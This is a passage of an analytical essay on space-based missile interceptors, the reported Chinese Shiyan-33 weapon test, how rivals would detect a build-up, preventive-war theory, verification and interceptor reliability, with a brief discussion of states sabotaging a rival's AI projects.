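The Chinese satellite Shiyan-33, launched on March 27, 2026, provides the first public test of how soon outsiders would recognize an interceptor. CGTN's *China launches test satellite for space environment experiment* (2026) gave its main purpose as scientific experiments. Hobbyists had listed the launch six days earlier on Space Launch Now's *Shiyan 33* (2026) page, where they used the zones set aside for falling rocket stages to help identify the rocket. In their entry for the satellite, they wrote "Actual usage not known."

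Shiyan-33 gave reason for suspicion from the start. No company or institute claimed to have developed the satellite, according to China in Space's *Mysterious Shiyan Research Satellite Launched From Cloudy Jiuquan [Long March 2C/YZ-1S]* (2026). But the same article lists four earlier satellites with similarly vague descriptions, so anyone who suspected Shiyan-33 on those grounds would have had to suspect the others too.

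Reuters reported on December 1 that in late October China had tested, in orbit, a weapon that could attack satellites (The Straits Times, *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say*, 2026). Three days later, Reuters reported that Shiyan-33 had fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth (The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say*, 2026).

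The evidence that China tested a space weapon is stronger than the evidence that the target was a missile. A Pentagon official confirmed the test, and ABC News' *China tested space weapon in October* (2026) cites two sources of its own for the date. The claim that the target was a missile comes from the three anonymous people who spoke to Reuters. Whether the projectile hit is unknown. Two people said the test left no dangerous debris, but that doesn't rule out a hit, because much of the wreckage of a missile hit in mid-flight would soon fall back to Earth.

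Commercial trackers missed the test when it happened. *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome* (Novelly, 2026) reports that when the company LeoLabs looked back through its radar data, it found anomalies on September 2 and October 27, but they were too slight to establish a link. Other observers noticed that the satellite's path lined up with a reported missile test on October 31, according to *This Chinese Satellite Just Fired A Space-Based Anti-Missile Interceptor* (Trevithick, 2026). Nobody has confirmed that the missile was the target, but if it was, LeoLabs' October anomaly came four days before the shot.

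Photographs did not settle it either. The American company Vantor photographed Shiyan-33 from about 50 kilometers away in August and November, and its pictures show steerable thrusters, solar panels and a ring that may have attached the satellite to its rocket. Trevithick sees no clear sign of a launcher, though he notes that an interceptor made for space need not look like a missile. Another company, HEO, saw protrusions "consistently pointing into the direction of motion". An analyst who already knew about the test might interpret these features as parts of a weapon, but many harmless satellites also have thrusters and protrusions.

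US officials identified Shiyan-33 as a weapon, according to Reuters' sources, but nobody has said publicly whether they did so before it fired. The public learned of the test about five weeks later, and only because people with inside knowledge told reporters about it.

China and Russia have their own radars and early-warning satellites, so the American government's knowledge is the better guide to how much they might see. North Korea has few such sensors and would depend much more on public information or on what its partners chose to share.

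### From one prototype to thousands

Shiyan-33 is weak evidence that a state could hide a whole constellation. The public missed one satellite that fired once, but a working defense needs many tests (29 hits in a row, by the earlier estimate). Even if outsiders had only a 10 percent chance of spotting each test, they would have a 95 percent chance of spotting at least one of the 29.

Earlier cases also suggest that governments can detect single shots, although nobody knows how many tests went undetected. Trevithick and Altman (2026) recall in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* that the United States accused Russia of firing a projectile from an inspection satellite in 2020.

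A rival watching for the build-up learns less from a large number of satellites than from a large number of tests. If 7,800 identical satellites share one good disguise, photographing all of them reveals no more than photographing one. The defender is more likely to be exposed through the factories, suppliers and crews behind the satellites, since one defector or stolen document could identify the whole constellation.

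The United States has announced its interceptors, so it also has little need to hide that they exist. It could more easily hide how many it is making. A factory that officially produces 1,560 replacements a year could add shifts or robots and store the extra satellites. China would know about the program but might still be surprised by how fast the constellation grew.

### Two ways to be wrong

Watchers can miss a real build-up or mistake a commercial constellation for a weapon. With the same evidence, reducing the risk of one error increases the risk of the other.

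Suppose the watcher looks for five suspicious signs, such as a very low orbit or an anonymous builder. Suppose also, for illustration, that each sign appears in 70 percent of real build-ups and 20 percent of commercial constellations, independently of the others.

| Signs needed to raise the alarm | Real build-ups missed | Commercial constellations taken for weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 67% |
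| 2 | 3% | 26% |
| 3 | 16% | 6% |
| 4 | 47% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 83% | 0.03% |

Most alarms may be false when real build-ups are rare, even if the error rates look low. If one in 20 large constellations is a real build-up and a watcher raises the alarm after seeing two signs, about five in six of those alarms will be false.

A defender who knows the signs will try to hide them. If hiding made each sign appear in only half of real build-ups, a watcher who waited for three signs would miss half of the build-ups instead of 16 percent.

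Automated tracking could help, because software can compare every satellite's movements with every known missile launch as they happen. LeoLabs looked closely at Shiyan-33 only after Reuters broke the story. But working satellites routinely change altitude, so an alert sensitive enough to catch the slight anomalies of September and October would also go off for many harmless changes in altitude.

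How many false alarms a rival can accept depends on how it would respond to them. China can add missiles on weak evidence, because each one costs it far less than it costs the defender to counter. It would need stronger evidence to attack a satellite network, because the mistake would be disastrous if the network turned out to be purely commercial.

### Inspection, notification and other checks

The watcher needs better evidence to make both errors rarer, and the most direct way to get it is to **inspect satellites before launch**. An X-ray would show an interceptor's large rocket motor, so inspectors would not have to see secret electronics. American inspectors did something similar on the ground from 1988 to 2001, when they watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and used X-rays to check that it was not shipping missiles banned by a treaty.

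Inspectors would need to check only a small number of satellites. If 5 percent of a constellation carried interceptors, a random sample of 60 satellites would include at least one that did about 95 percent of the time, however large the constellation was. This works only if inspectors can choose from everything the defender launches. A defender could keep its interceptors at another site, but other countries would see any launch that skipped inspection.

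Secrecy is the greater obstacle. The United States and China both launch spy satellites and would be reluctant to let a rival X-ray them. For a program like Golden Dome, whose interceptors are no secret, inspectors would instead have to check that the number of interceptors stayed within a limit. The two sides would first have to agree on that limit, and inspectors would then have to count interceptors in factories and warehouses as well as at launch sites.

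**Notification** is easier to agree on but reveals less. A UN convention from the 1970s already asks governments to register each satellite and state its general function, but a description like "space environment research" is vague enough to cover almost anything. The FCC adopted a rule in 2026 that makes satellite operators share tracking data, according to Breaking Defense (2026). A rival could use this data, which is meant to prevent collisions, to locate a satellite but not to identify its payload, and radar can usually locate the satellite anyway. Existing law also doesn't require a state to declare an interceptor as a weapon. Randolph (2026), in *It's official*, notes that the only weapons the Outer Space Treaty bans from orbit are weapons of mass destruction.

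**Inspection in orbit** needs no permission from the other side. Canada studied an inspection satellite, Paxsat A, in the 1980s. But photographs don't show what is inside a satellite, and Trevithick and Altman point out that a satellite able to get close enough to inspect another could also ram it. A large fleet of inspection satellites might therefore alarm the country it was supposed to reassure.

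States could also limit orbits instead of payloads, since radar can measure a satellite's altitude without anyone's cooperation. The minimum altitude would have to be about 840 kilometers to keep 4 km/s interceptors from reaching Hami's current missiles. That would also ban Starlink, the largest commercial network, which flies at around 500 kilometers. A cap on the number of satellites near 300 kilometers would affect fewer companies, but interceptors could still work from 500 kilometers with a somewhat larger constellation.

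A ban on tests against missiles would be easier to monitor than any limit on payloads. Each test would require a target launch that early-warning satellites can see, and a country would need many tests before it could trust its interceptors. Monitors would have to distinguish these tests from ordinary missile launches that pass beneath a satellite, as the uncertainty over October 31 illustrates. The United States would also have to give up the orbital tests it plans for 2027 and 2028, just after China has reportedly conducted one.

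## Judging whether a rival would strike before the defense is finished

A rival that notices the build-up in time may still expect to lose the production race. It could then consider a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a future shift in power. This differs from a pre-emptive strike, which a state launches because it thinks an enemy attack is imminent. Levy's *Preventive War* sums up the preventive motive as "better now than later".

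### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that agree on who would win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to reach one. Governments may bluff about their strength or resolve, which leads to miscalculation. But even two governments that understand each other perfectly can go to war if one is growing stronger and cannot commit to keeping a bargain it made while weak.

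In Fearon's model, the rising state makes a demand in each period, and the declining state either accepts or fights. The winner of a war gets its way from then on. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ in every later period. It can offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will demand more, and both sides know this. Even if the rising state gives up everything in the first period, the declining state does better by fighting when

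δp₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²

Here c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values the next period compared with this one. Fighting becomes more attractive when the shift in power is larger, δ is higher or c is lower.

Fearon adds that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will otherwise have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an attack later. If the United States finished a disarming defense and sincerely promised never to strike China first, China would still have to negotiate over Taiwan with a country it could no longer deter.

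Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a version that is easier to apply. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, a patient declining state fights when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

In the model, a war that destroys 10 percent of the stakes is worth fighting to prevent a shift in probability of more than 11 percentage points. If the war destroys 25 percent, the shift must exceed 33 points. At 50 percent or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points. A nuclear war between major powers would probably destroy more than half of what either side values, so the model gives no reason to start a preventive one. The model doesn't rule out smaller attacks, but it describes them poorly because it treats every war as a fight to the finish.

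In Powell's account, a state may fight even without a sudden shift, because deterring its rival forever would cost more than removing the threat. This motive is weak for China as long as a new missile costs far less than the satellites needed to offset it. It would become stronger if AI made those satellites cheaper than the missile.

### Windows that states use and windows they ignore

Political scientists use the term "window" for a period in which a state's relative strength is about to fall. During a window of vulnerability, the state is becoming less able to defend itself. Stephen Van Evera, who has made one of the strongest cases that windows cause wars, cites Japan in 1941. In September, its naval chief of staff argued that Japan still had a chance of winning but was growing weaker, and three months later Japan attacked the United States. Van Evera also thinks windows do harm even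 when no one deliberately chooses war, because declining states take bigger risks in a crisis and leave less time for diplomacy.

Richard Ned Lebow examined the same idea in 1984 and found that states often don't use their windows of opportunity. Germany, for example, went to war in 1914 but not in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and the opportunity was better. He and Janice Gross Stein later concluded from case studies that governments resort to force more out of need than opportunity. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow compiled data on wars since 1648 and found that great and rising powers seldom fought mainly for security.

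These findings conflict less than they appear to, because fear of decline can push a government toward war without being its main motive. Fearon thinks this happened in 1914, when German leaders accepted a serious risk of war because they feared Russia's growing army, although they still hoped Russia would back down. According to Military Strategy Magazine, declining states have mostly responded to rising rivals by buying more weapons and enlarging their armies. None of this evidence includes a nuclear power about to lose its ability to retaliate, so it can't settle how one would behave.

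States sometimes fear a window of vulnerability that does not exist. In the 1970s, many American planners feared that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy most American missiles in their silos. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet force and that the window never existed. China or Russia could similarly overestimate an American constellation, particularly if Washington exaggerated how well it worked.

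Uncertainty about the build-up is also dangerous. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that peace prevails in their model when everyone can see a state decide to arm, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming. If a state can arm in secret, it may try to finish before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that Iraq no longer had. Announcing a constellation is safer in this respect than building it in secret, but only if rivals can also see how fast the constellation is growing.

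### A test for striking now

A government can start with a simple comparison. If attacking would remove the danger completely, it pays only when

p × L > C

where p is the chance of being disarmed later, L is the loss if that happens, and C is the expected cost of attacking now, including the risk of escalation. Most attacks would remove only part of the danger. If r is the share of the risk that an attack removes, the condition becomes

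p × r × L > C

The table applies this with invented numbers, setting the loss from being disarmed at 100 and the loss from a nuclear war at 500. Nuclear war has the higher number because a disarmed country has to give in to its rival's demands but still has its cities.

| Action now | Expected cost | Share of risk removed | Chance of being disarmed needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the defender | 500 | 100% | Impossible, as it would have to exceed 100% |
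| Attack on a few uncrewed satellites | 6 (a 1% chance of nuclear war, plus 1 for other retaliation) | 20% | 30% |
| Sabotage of factories or software | 1 (a 0.1% chance of nuclear war, plus 0.5 for other retaliation) | 10% | 10% |

A nuclear attack fails the test even if the rival is certain to be disarmed, because the defender can still retaliate. Attacking a few satellites kills nobody directly, so whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on the risk of escalation. If the chance of nuclear war were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the expected loss from the attack would be 26, and it could never be worthwhile. Sabotage reduces the risk of being disarmed by less, but its expected loss is small and it is easy to deny, so a government might try it on fairly weak evidence.

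False alarms strongly affect whether a rival has reason to strike. In the earlier example, a watcher who acted on two suspicious signs was wrong about five times in six. Even if every real build-up would disarm the rival, its chance of being disarmed after seeing those two signs would be only about 17 percent. That is enough to justify sabotage but not an attack on satellites.

The rival can also reduce its chance of being disarmed by adding missiles. If that lowered the chance to 5 percent, both sabotage and an attack on satellites would do the rival more harm than good. China can add missiles more easily than Russia or North Korea, so it has less reason to attack. But a smaller power might also reduce the danger less by attacking, because it would have fewer weapons to use against the satellites.

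An attack on the constellation is most effective at the start of deployment, when the rival has the least evidence that the satellites carry interceptors. If an early attack removed 50 percent of the risk instead of 20, a 12 percent chance of being disarmed would justify it. But by the time the rival is sure that the satellites are armed, there may be too many of them to destroy.

The comparison changes in a crisis if a government thinks a nuclear attack is already on its way. It then expects war whether or not it launches, so launching adds much less to the harm it expects. A pre-emptive nuclear strike could then look reasonable, even though a preventive one makes no sense.

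### Decisions from the Cold War

The United States faced a version of this choice around 1950. The Soviet Union had tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949 and had only a handful a year later, while the United States had about 300. Some officials wanted to use the advantage while it lasted. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews argued in a public speech for starting a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned his remarks. NSC 68, a major review of American strategy from that April, had already rejected a preventive war. It said that an atomic attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find such an attack morally repugnant.

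By that test, the attack's drawbacks were too great and it would have removed too little of the danger. The idea of preventive war persisted for a few years. In 1953, a presidential study group warned that the United States' position was getting worse with time and favored a more aggressive policy, even at a substantial risk of general war. The Eisenhower administration formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

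The decision about China is a better comparison for a limited strike, because the United States could have attacked a few nuclear sites without invading. In July 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, but Moscow wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided to let China's first nuclear test go ahead, which it did a month later. State Department analysts had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power, and that a strike would probably only delay it. A strike would have demanded fairly little compared with the options in 1950, but the United States also expected to lose little by not striking.

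The same reasoning can favor a strike. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. It saw a nuclear-armed enemy as a threat to its survival. Neither Iraq nor Syria could respond with nuclear weapons, but a country defending an interceptor constellation could.

The Soviet response to the Strategic Defense Initiative is the closest precedent for how a rival might respond to the constellation itself. In March 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the Initiative an attempt to disarm his country. Soviet scientists argued that cheaper countermeasures could defeat it, and the government funded a range of responses. In May 1987 the government tried to put a test platform for an anti-satellite laser into orbit, but it fell into the Pacific.

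The Soviet Union also responded with diplomacy. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept its space defenses in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. Gorbachev later dropped the condition to get a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union armed itself, negotiated and prepared ways to attack satellites, but it never had to decide whether to attack, because the United States never deployed a space-based interceptor. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence about how a rival would react to thousands of satellites in orbit.

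### The most dangerous stage of the build-up

Glenn Kent and Randall DeValk of the RAND Corporation concluded in 1986 that the transition from deterrence by retaliation to protection by defenses could pass through a dangerous middle stage. In that stage, each side's defenses are too weak to stop a full attack but strong enough to stop most of the weapons the other side has left after a first strike. Each side then does much better by striking first than by waiting. They also found that cutting offensive weapons during the transition could make it safer.

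The Hami silo field shows where that stage would fall for a one-sided American build-up. Suppose an American first strike would destroy 95 percent of the 110 missiles there and leave six. At about 250 satellites per missile, and with every interceptor hitting its target, the results are:

| Satellites in orbit | Missiles that get through if China launches all 110 first | Missiles that get through if China waits and six survive |
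|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 106 | 2 |
| 1,500 | 104 | 0 |
| 7,800 | 79 | 0 |
| 27,000 | 0 | 0 |

With between about 1,500 and 27,000 satellites in orbit, the missiles at Hami deter only if China can launch them before they are hit. Launching first would still be disastrous for China, because it couldn't stop the American response. But in a crisis its leaders would know that waiting might leave them unable to retaliate.

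How long this stage lasts depends on production. In the earlier race model, where the defender's output doubles every year, the constellation enters the dangerous range after about 10 months and leaves it after 3.9 years. Without AI, it enters after 2.7 years and never leaves, because it levels off at 10,000 satellites. The CBO's constellation of 7,800 would also stay in the dangerous range for as long as the United States maintained it.

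China's submarines and mobile launchers would make the period before the defense is finished less dangerous if enough of them survived a first strike. The risk of a strike is also harder to judge when both sides build defenses, because each side's defense protects some of its own missiles from a first strike.

Charles Glaser argued in 1984 that peace would be fragile even if two countries both had near-perfect defenses, because a small improvement in one side's offense could suddenly matter a great deal. Being able to land ten more warheads makes little difference when each side can already land hundreds, but it could decide a war if neither side could land any before. Both countries would therefore have strong reasons to keep looking for ways through the other's defenses, and a government that found one might hide it.

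### Sabotaging the AI instead of the satellites

If the constellation depends on AI, a rival could attack the AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that threats of this kind already restrain the leading powers, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. In their view, any state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. A missile defense that removes a rival's ability to retaliate is among the "superweapons" they think could provoke such sabotage.

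Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a rival could escalate. It starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data or its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Next come open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. If those fail, the rival could bomb the data center, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary. The last step is a wider conflict. They argue that defending against these attacks is impractical, since burying a large data center could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

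The proposal borrows from the history of missile defense. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their defenses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, partly to preserve mutual vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reach similar understandings not to fortify their AI data centers. They also suggest building data centers far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services.

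A rival's main difficulty is knowing when to act. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that superintelligence will probably leave no equivalent evidence, and that governments may recognize it only gradually. A rival might then act too late or attack a project that posed no threat. The essay also notes that uncertainty could restrain governments, because a leader unsure of the nuclear balance has less reason to trust that a first strike would succeed.

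Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only early, before the leader has trained AI good enough to keep its advantage. He also expects physical attacks on data centers or researchers to start wars. If he is right, a rival would have to use the less risky forms of sabotage when it is least sure of the danger, and later forms would carry a much greater risk of war. A government can decide on nuclear retaliation with less uncertainty, because it can wait until it has been attacked.

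Sabotaging the leader's AI would delay the constellation less as the program advanced. In the earlier illustration, the program took 11.2 years without AI and 4.5 years with AI and robots, so permanently disabling the AI on the first day could delay the defense by up to 6.7 years. The delay would be shorter if the design was already finished and the factory could run with human workers. The leader could also restore a damaged model from a copy, so the rival might have to repeat its attacks.

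*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that mutual threats will produce a standoff. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, chiefly because neither side could commit itself to a bargain. The disagreement depends largely on whether quiet sabotage would be enough. States would have little reason to go further if sabotage reliably delayed a rival's project, but if it failed, their fear of the project could lead them to escalate.

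### Choices that would lower the incentive

**Limiting the number of satellites** would keep the constellation below the size at which it threatens a rival's ability to retaliate. For Hami, that size is about 1,500 satellites if six missiles survive a first strike. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping a single solid-fuel North Korean missile would take 1,600, so a limit low enough to reassure China would leave the United States with almost no defense against North Korea. If half of Hami's missiles could survive a first strike, the limit could rise to about 13,600 satellites, well above the CBO's figure of 7,800. The United States could therefore keep a useful regional defense more safely if it accepted a larger or better protected Chinese force. It could also give up some of the weapons it would use against silos, but it would then be less able to limit damage in a war.

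Pimpale argues that the leader has no incentive to join such a treaty, because only the weaker side would gain. But in Fearon's model, a rising state may benefit from limiting its own strength if this prevents an attack while it is still vulnerable. European powers that had taken territory sometimes did something similar by letting rivals make compensating gains. How much the leader should concede depends on how seriously it takes the threat of attack or sabotage. The treaty would also have to cover satellites stored on the ground.

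**Shared defenses** would protect the rival too. Reagan offered to share Strategic Defense Initiative technology, but Gorbachev didn't believe him and pointed out that the United States wouldn't even share dairy equipment. Sharing the design would also show the rival how to defeat it. Joint control would avoid some of these problems, but each government would need a veto to feel safe, and an interceptor may have to fire within 30 to 75 seconds of a missile's launch, which would leave little time to decide whether to use the veto.

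**Slow deployment** reduces the shift in power that the rival faces at once. If war would destroy 20 percent of the stakes, Powell's condition makes fighting worthwhile only when the next shift exceeds 25 points. A sudden shift of 60 points passes that threshold, but three steps of 20 do not, provided the two sides can adjust their bargain between steps. Slow deployment also gives the rival time to add missiles, so a leader who wants a disarming defense would be giving up the speed the plan depends on. It lowers the risk of a preventive strike but may raise the risk of a pre-emptive one, because the constellation stays in the dangerous middle stage for longer.

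**Credible signals** could help if the rival is unsure what the defender wants. The rival learns little from a verbal promise, since a government planning to disarm it would make the same one. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which the declining state takes limited precautions short of war. Those precautions reduce what the rising state can gain by pretending to be friendly, so its cooperative acts become more believable. In the model, this prevents war even when the shift in power is large, unless the two sides' goals are known to be incompatible. However, some rivalry continues between states that might have had no quarrel. China's new missiles could serve as such a precaution, but the United States might see them as a reason to build faster.

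The rival can adopt **launch on warning** without anyone's agreement. This means launching before the attacking warheads arrive, as China's new early-warning system is meant to allow. If it worked, the defense would face all 110 missiles at Hami instead of six, and the dangerous range would largely disappear. But it would also raise the risk of nuclear war by mistake. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly judged the warning to be false. If the policy added a 0.1 percent chance of a mistaken launch each year, the chance over 20 years would be about 2 percent. On the scale used in the test, that is a loss of 10, so the policy would have to reduce the chance of being disarmed by more than 10 percentage points to be worth it.

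The leader could also make launch on warning harder. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could travel 2,000 kilometers in about 10 minutes, and he expects AI-assisted cyberattacks to confuse or delay warning systems. A rival that feared this might automate more of the decision to launch. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system, and Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system for retaliating after its leaders have been killed.

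## Judging how sure a leader would have to be

A rival that fears a disarming defense can act on a rough guess about how well it works. The leader who controls the defense needs a much better estimate of how many warheads would get through and how likely it is that none would, because relying on the defense and being wrong could mean losing whole cities.

### From reliability to damage

Suppose a rival launches 300 missiles. The defender fires two interceptors at each, and each interceptor hits 90 percent of the time. A missile escapes only if both miss, which happens in one case in 100. On average, three missiles get through. The chance that none does is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent.

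If each missile carries three warheads, nine arrive on average. The American Physical Society estimates a million deaths from one warhead over a major city, so nine could kill nine million people. The table shows the effect of more shots. Its last column assumes all 300 missiles are at Hami, where each shot at each missile requires about 250 satellites.

| Shots at each missile | Missiles that get through on average | Warheads that arrive on average | Chance that none gets through | Satellites needed |
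|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 90 | Almost zero | 74,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 5% | 149,000 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 74% | 223,000 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 97% | 298,000 |

A defender could save interceptors by firing one, checking whether it hit and firing again only after a miss. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (Mostly Missile Defense, 2012) points out that this works only if the defender can judge the first result quickly and accurately. There is seldom time for this in the boost phase, so the defender has to fire all the shots at once.

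Official goals for missile defense have been more modest. In the 1990s, the United States wanted 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of an attack of up to 20 warheads, with four interceptors fired at each. A defense that just met this standard against 20 warheads would have a 67 percent chance of stopping them all. It would let about six through in an attack of 300.

### Faults that every shot shares

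These figures assume that each miss is independent of the others. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, separates misses by single interceptors from faults that spoil every shot at a target. The defense may fail to track the target, mistake a warhead for a decoy or fail to send the interceptors their data. His formula is

chance of stopping a target = T × (1 − (1 − k)ⁿ)

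Here k is the chance that one interceptor hits, n is the number fired, and T is the chance that no shared fault occurs. Firing more interceptors raises only the second part of the formula. If T is 99 percent, at least three of the 300 missiles escape on average, however many interceptors the defender fires. Wilkening calculates that T has to be at least 97.8 percent for an 80 percent chance of stopping all ten warheads in an attack. For the same chance of stopping all 300 missiles, T would have to be about 99.93 percent.

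Some faults could disable the whole defense at once. A software error might make every satellite aim at the wrong point, or the rival might have a countermeasure that nobody foresaw. Suppose such a fault has a 5 percent chance of occurring and would let all 300 missiles through. With two shots at each missile, the average number that get through rises from 3 to about 18. A third and fourth shot lower the average only to 15.

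The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is. With two independent shots at each missile, three missiles get through on average, and the chance of more than ten getting through is less than one in 3,000. A defense that has a 1 percent chance of stopping nothing, and otherwise stops every missile, has the same average.

A second layer of defense can help more than extra shots from the first. In Wilkening's example, two layers that each stop 97 percent of warheads together stop about 99.9 percent, but only if they fail independently. In his case of 100 warheads aimed at an ally's cities, faults common to both layers have to stay below about 0.1 percent. If the same AI system assigned targets for both layers, one error could make both fail.

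A first strike reduces the number of missiles the defense has to stop, but both might depend on the same satellites, communications and software, so one fault could weaken both. Suppose that nine times in ten the strike destroys 99 percent of the 300 missiles and the defense stops 99 percent of the rest, but that one time in ten the strike destroys only half and the defense stops only half of the rest. An analyst who averaged each success rate separately and multiplied the results would expect about one missile to get through. The true average is between seven and eight, because the strike and the defense do badly at the same time.

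Patriot, the US Army's defense against shorter-range missiles, shows how far a wartime result can fall below expectations. After the 1991 Gulf War, officials first claimed a 96 percent success rate against Iraqi missiles. Wilkening gives a later estimate of 9 to 25 percent for each shot, and possibly less. Iraq used no deliberate countermeasures, but its missiles were so badly built that they broke up and swerved on the way down, which made them harder to intercept. If interceptors expected to hit 90 percent of the time hit only 25 percent of the time, 169 of the 300 missiles would get past two shots each. Later interceptors have done better, but their designers could learn from what went wrong in 1991, while a leader relying on a disarming defense would need it to work the first time it was used in war.

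### What tests can prove

A run of successful tests sets an upper limit on how often the defense fails. If it fails in a share f of cases, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Testers can reject any failure rate that would make their unbroken run less than 5 percent likely. This gives a rule of thumb:

failure rate, with 95 percent confidence, is below about 3 ÷ n

To expect fewer than one of 300 missiles to get through, the defender needs a failure rate below one in 300. Showing that takes about 900 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the defender needs about 1,400 tests in total.

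Each of these tests would fire two interceptors at a realistic target missile. At five a month, 900 tests would take 15 years. The 1,800 interceptors would cost about $40 billion at the CBO's price but only $180 million at Pimpale's. In either case, the 900 targets would cost another $18 billion at $20 million each, the low price assumed earlier for a rival's missile and silo.

A leader most needs to know whether the interceptors share faults that could make two shots miss together. If two shots fail independently, each needs to hit only about 94 percent of the time for both to miss less than once in 300. About 50 flawless tests of single interceptors would show that hit rate, but they wouldn't show that the shots fail independently.

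Testing one missile at a time is also unlikely to reveal a fault that appears only when hundreds launch together. To show with the same confidence that the whole defense has less than a 1 percent chance of collapsing, the defender would need about 300 successful full-scale rehearsals with real missiles, which is more than any country could hold.

### The midcourse system's record

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the American system with interceptors in Alaska and California, has the best public test record of any defense against long-range missiles. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2018) lists 10 hits in 18 attempts since 1999. A later edition lists 12 in 19, probably because the agency counted two hits for a 2019 test that fired two interceptors at one target. Another success in December 2023 brings the total to 13 in 20.

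Thirteen hits in 20 attempts is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a true hit rate anywhere from 41 to 85 percent. If a defender fired four such interceptors at each of 300 missiles and the misses were independent, about 36 missiles would get through at the low end of that range, while at the high end there would be an 86 percent chance that none did.

The total may understate the reliability of the newest interceptors, because it includes early prototypes. In one test in 2000, the cooling of the kill vehicle's infrared sensor failed, and in another that year the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. Engineers can fix such faults, and every attempt since 2018 has succeeded. But fixes also change the interceptor, and there have been too few tests since then to prove much about the changed design. Including the agency's other interceptors, which mostly face shorter-range missiles,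 raises its overall record to 92 hits in 112 attempts, or 82 percent.

The tests were also easier than a real attack. In several early tests, the only decoy was a large balloon, and the March 2002 test used one large and two small balloons (Lewis and Grego, *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*, 2021). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests* (2019) concludes that none of the 18 tests through 2018 included realistic decoys or other countermeasures.

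The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, accepts that the Missile Defense System can defend the United States, but only against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. In its fiscal year 2025 report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the office says the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability instead of making them realistic. The office had rejected the agency's test plan in December 2024 because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests.

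Interceptors in orbit would do a different job, so their hit rate could be better or worse than this. The record is a better guide to the pace of testing. The United States made about 20 attempts between 1999 and 2023, and at that pace 900 tests would take about a thousand years.

### Could AI simulation replace flight tests?

Simulation is the obvious way to close such a gap, and AI could improve it greatly. In its fiscal year 2024 report, DOT&E judged the simulations of the American system "not adequate to conduct operational assessments". AI might solve some of the problems behind that judgment, such as models of enemy missiles that could take several years to build and computers that had trouble simulating complex attacks in real time. The Missile Defense Agency had also stopped funding a detailed digital model of the whole system, which DOT&E says is needed to fully assess how well the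 system works.

Better AI could build these models faster and simulate an attack millions of times with small variations. A defender could then use its flight tests for the cases where the simulated results were least certain. AI could also search the control software for errors, which would reduce the risk of one of the most dangerous shared faults.

Flight tests would still have to show that the simulation matched reality. DOT&E wants realistic intercepts partly because they supply the data for checking the models. CSIS's *Ground-based Interceptor Development*, which reviews 31 flight and intercept tests of the midcourse system's interceptors, calls such tests one of the best ways to find flaws that ground tests miss. The 1992 audit of Brilliant Pebbles raised a similar concern about simulations of interceptors that nobody had built.

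The rival's secrets are a harder limit. DOT&E has warned since 2021 that adversaries develop new threats faster than the United States can model them. AI might remove that delay for weapons American intelligence has seen, but not for weapons the rival has hidden. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy made the same point about cyberattacks on a rival's command networks. An attacker can rehearse only against a copy of the target, and the copy's accuracy is limited by what the attacker knows about the target.

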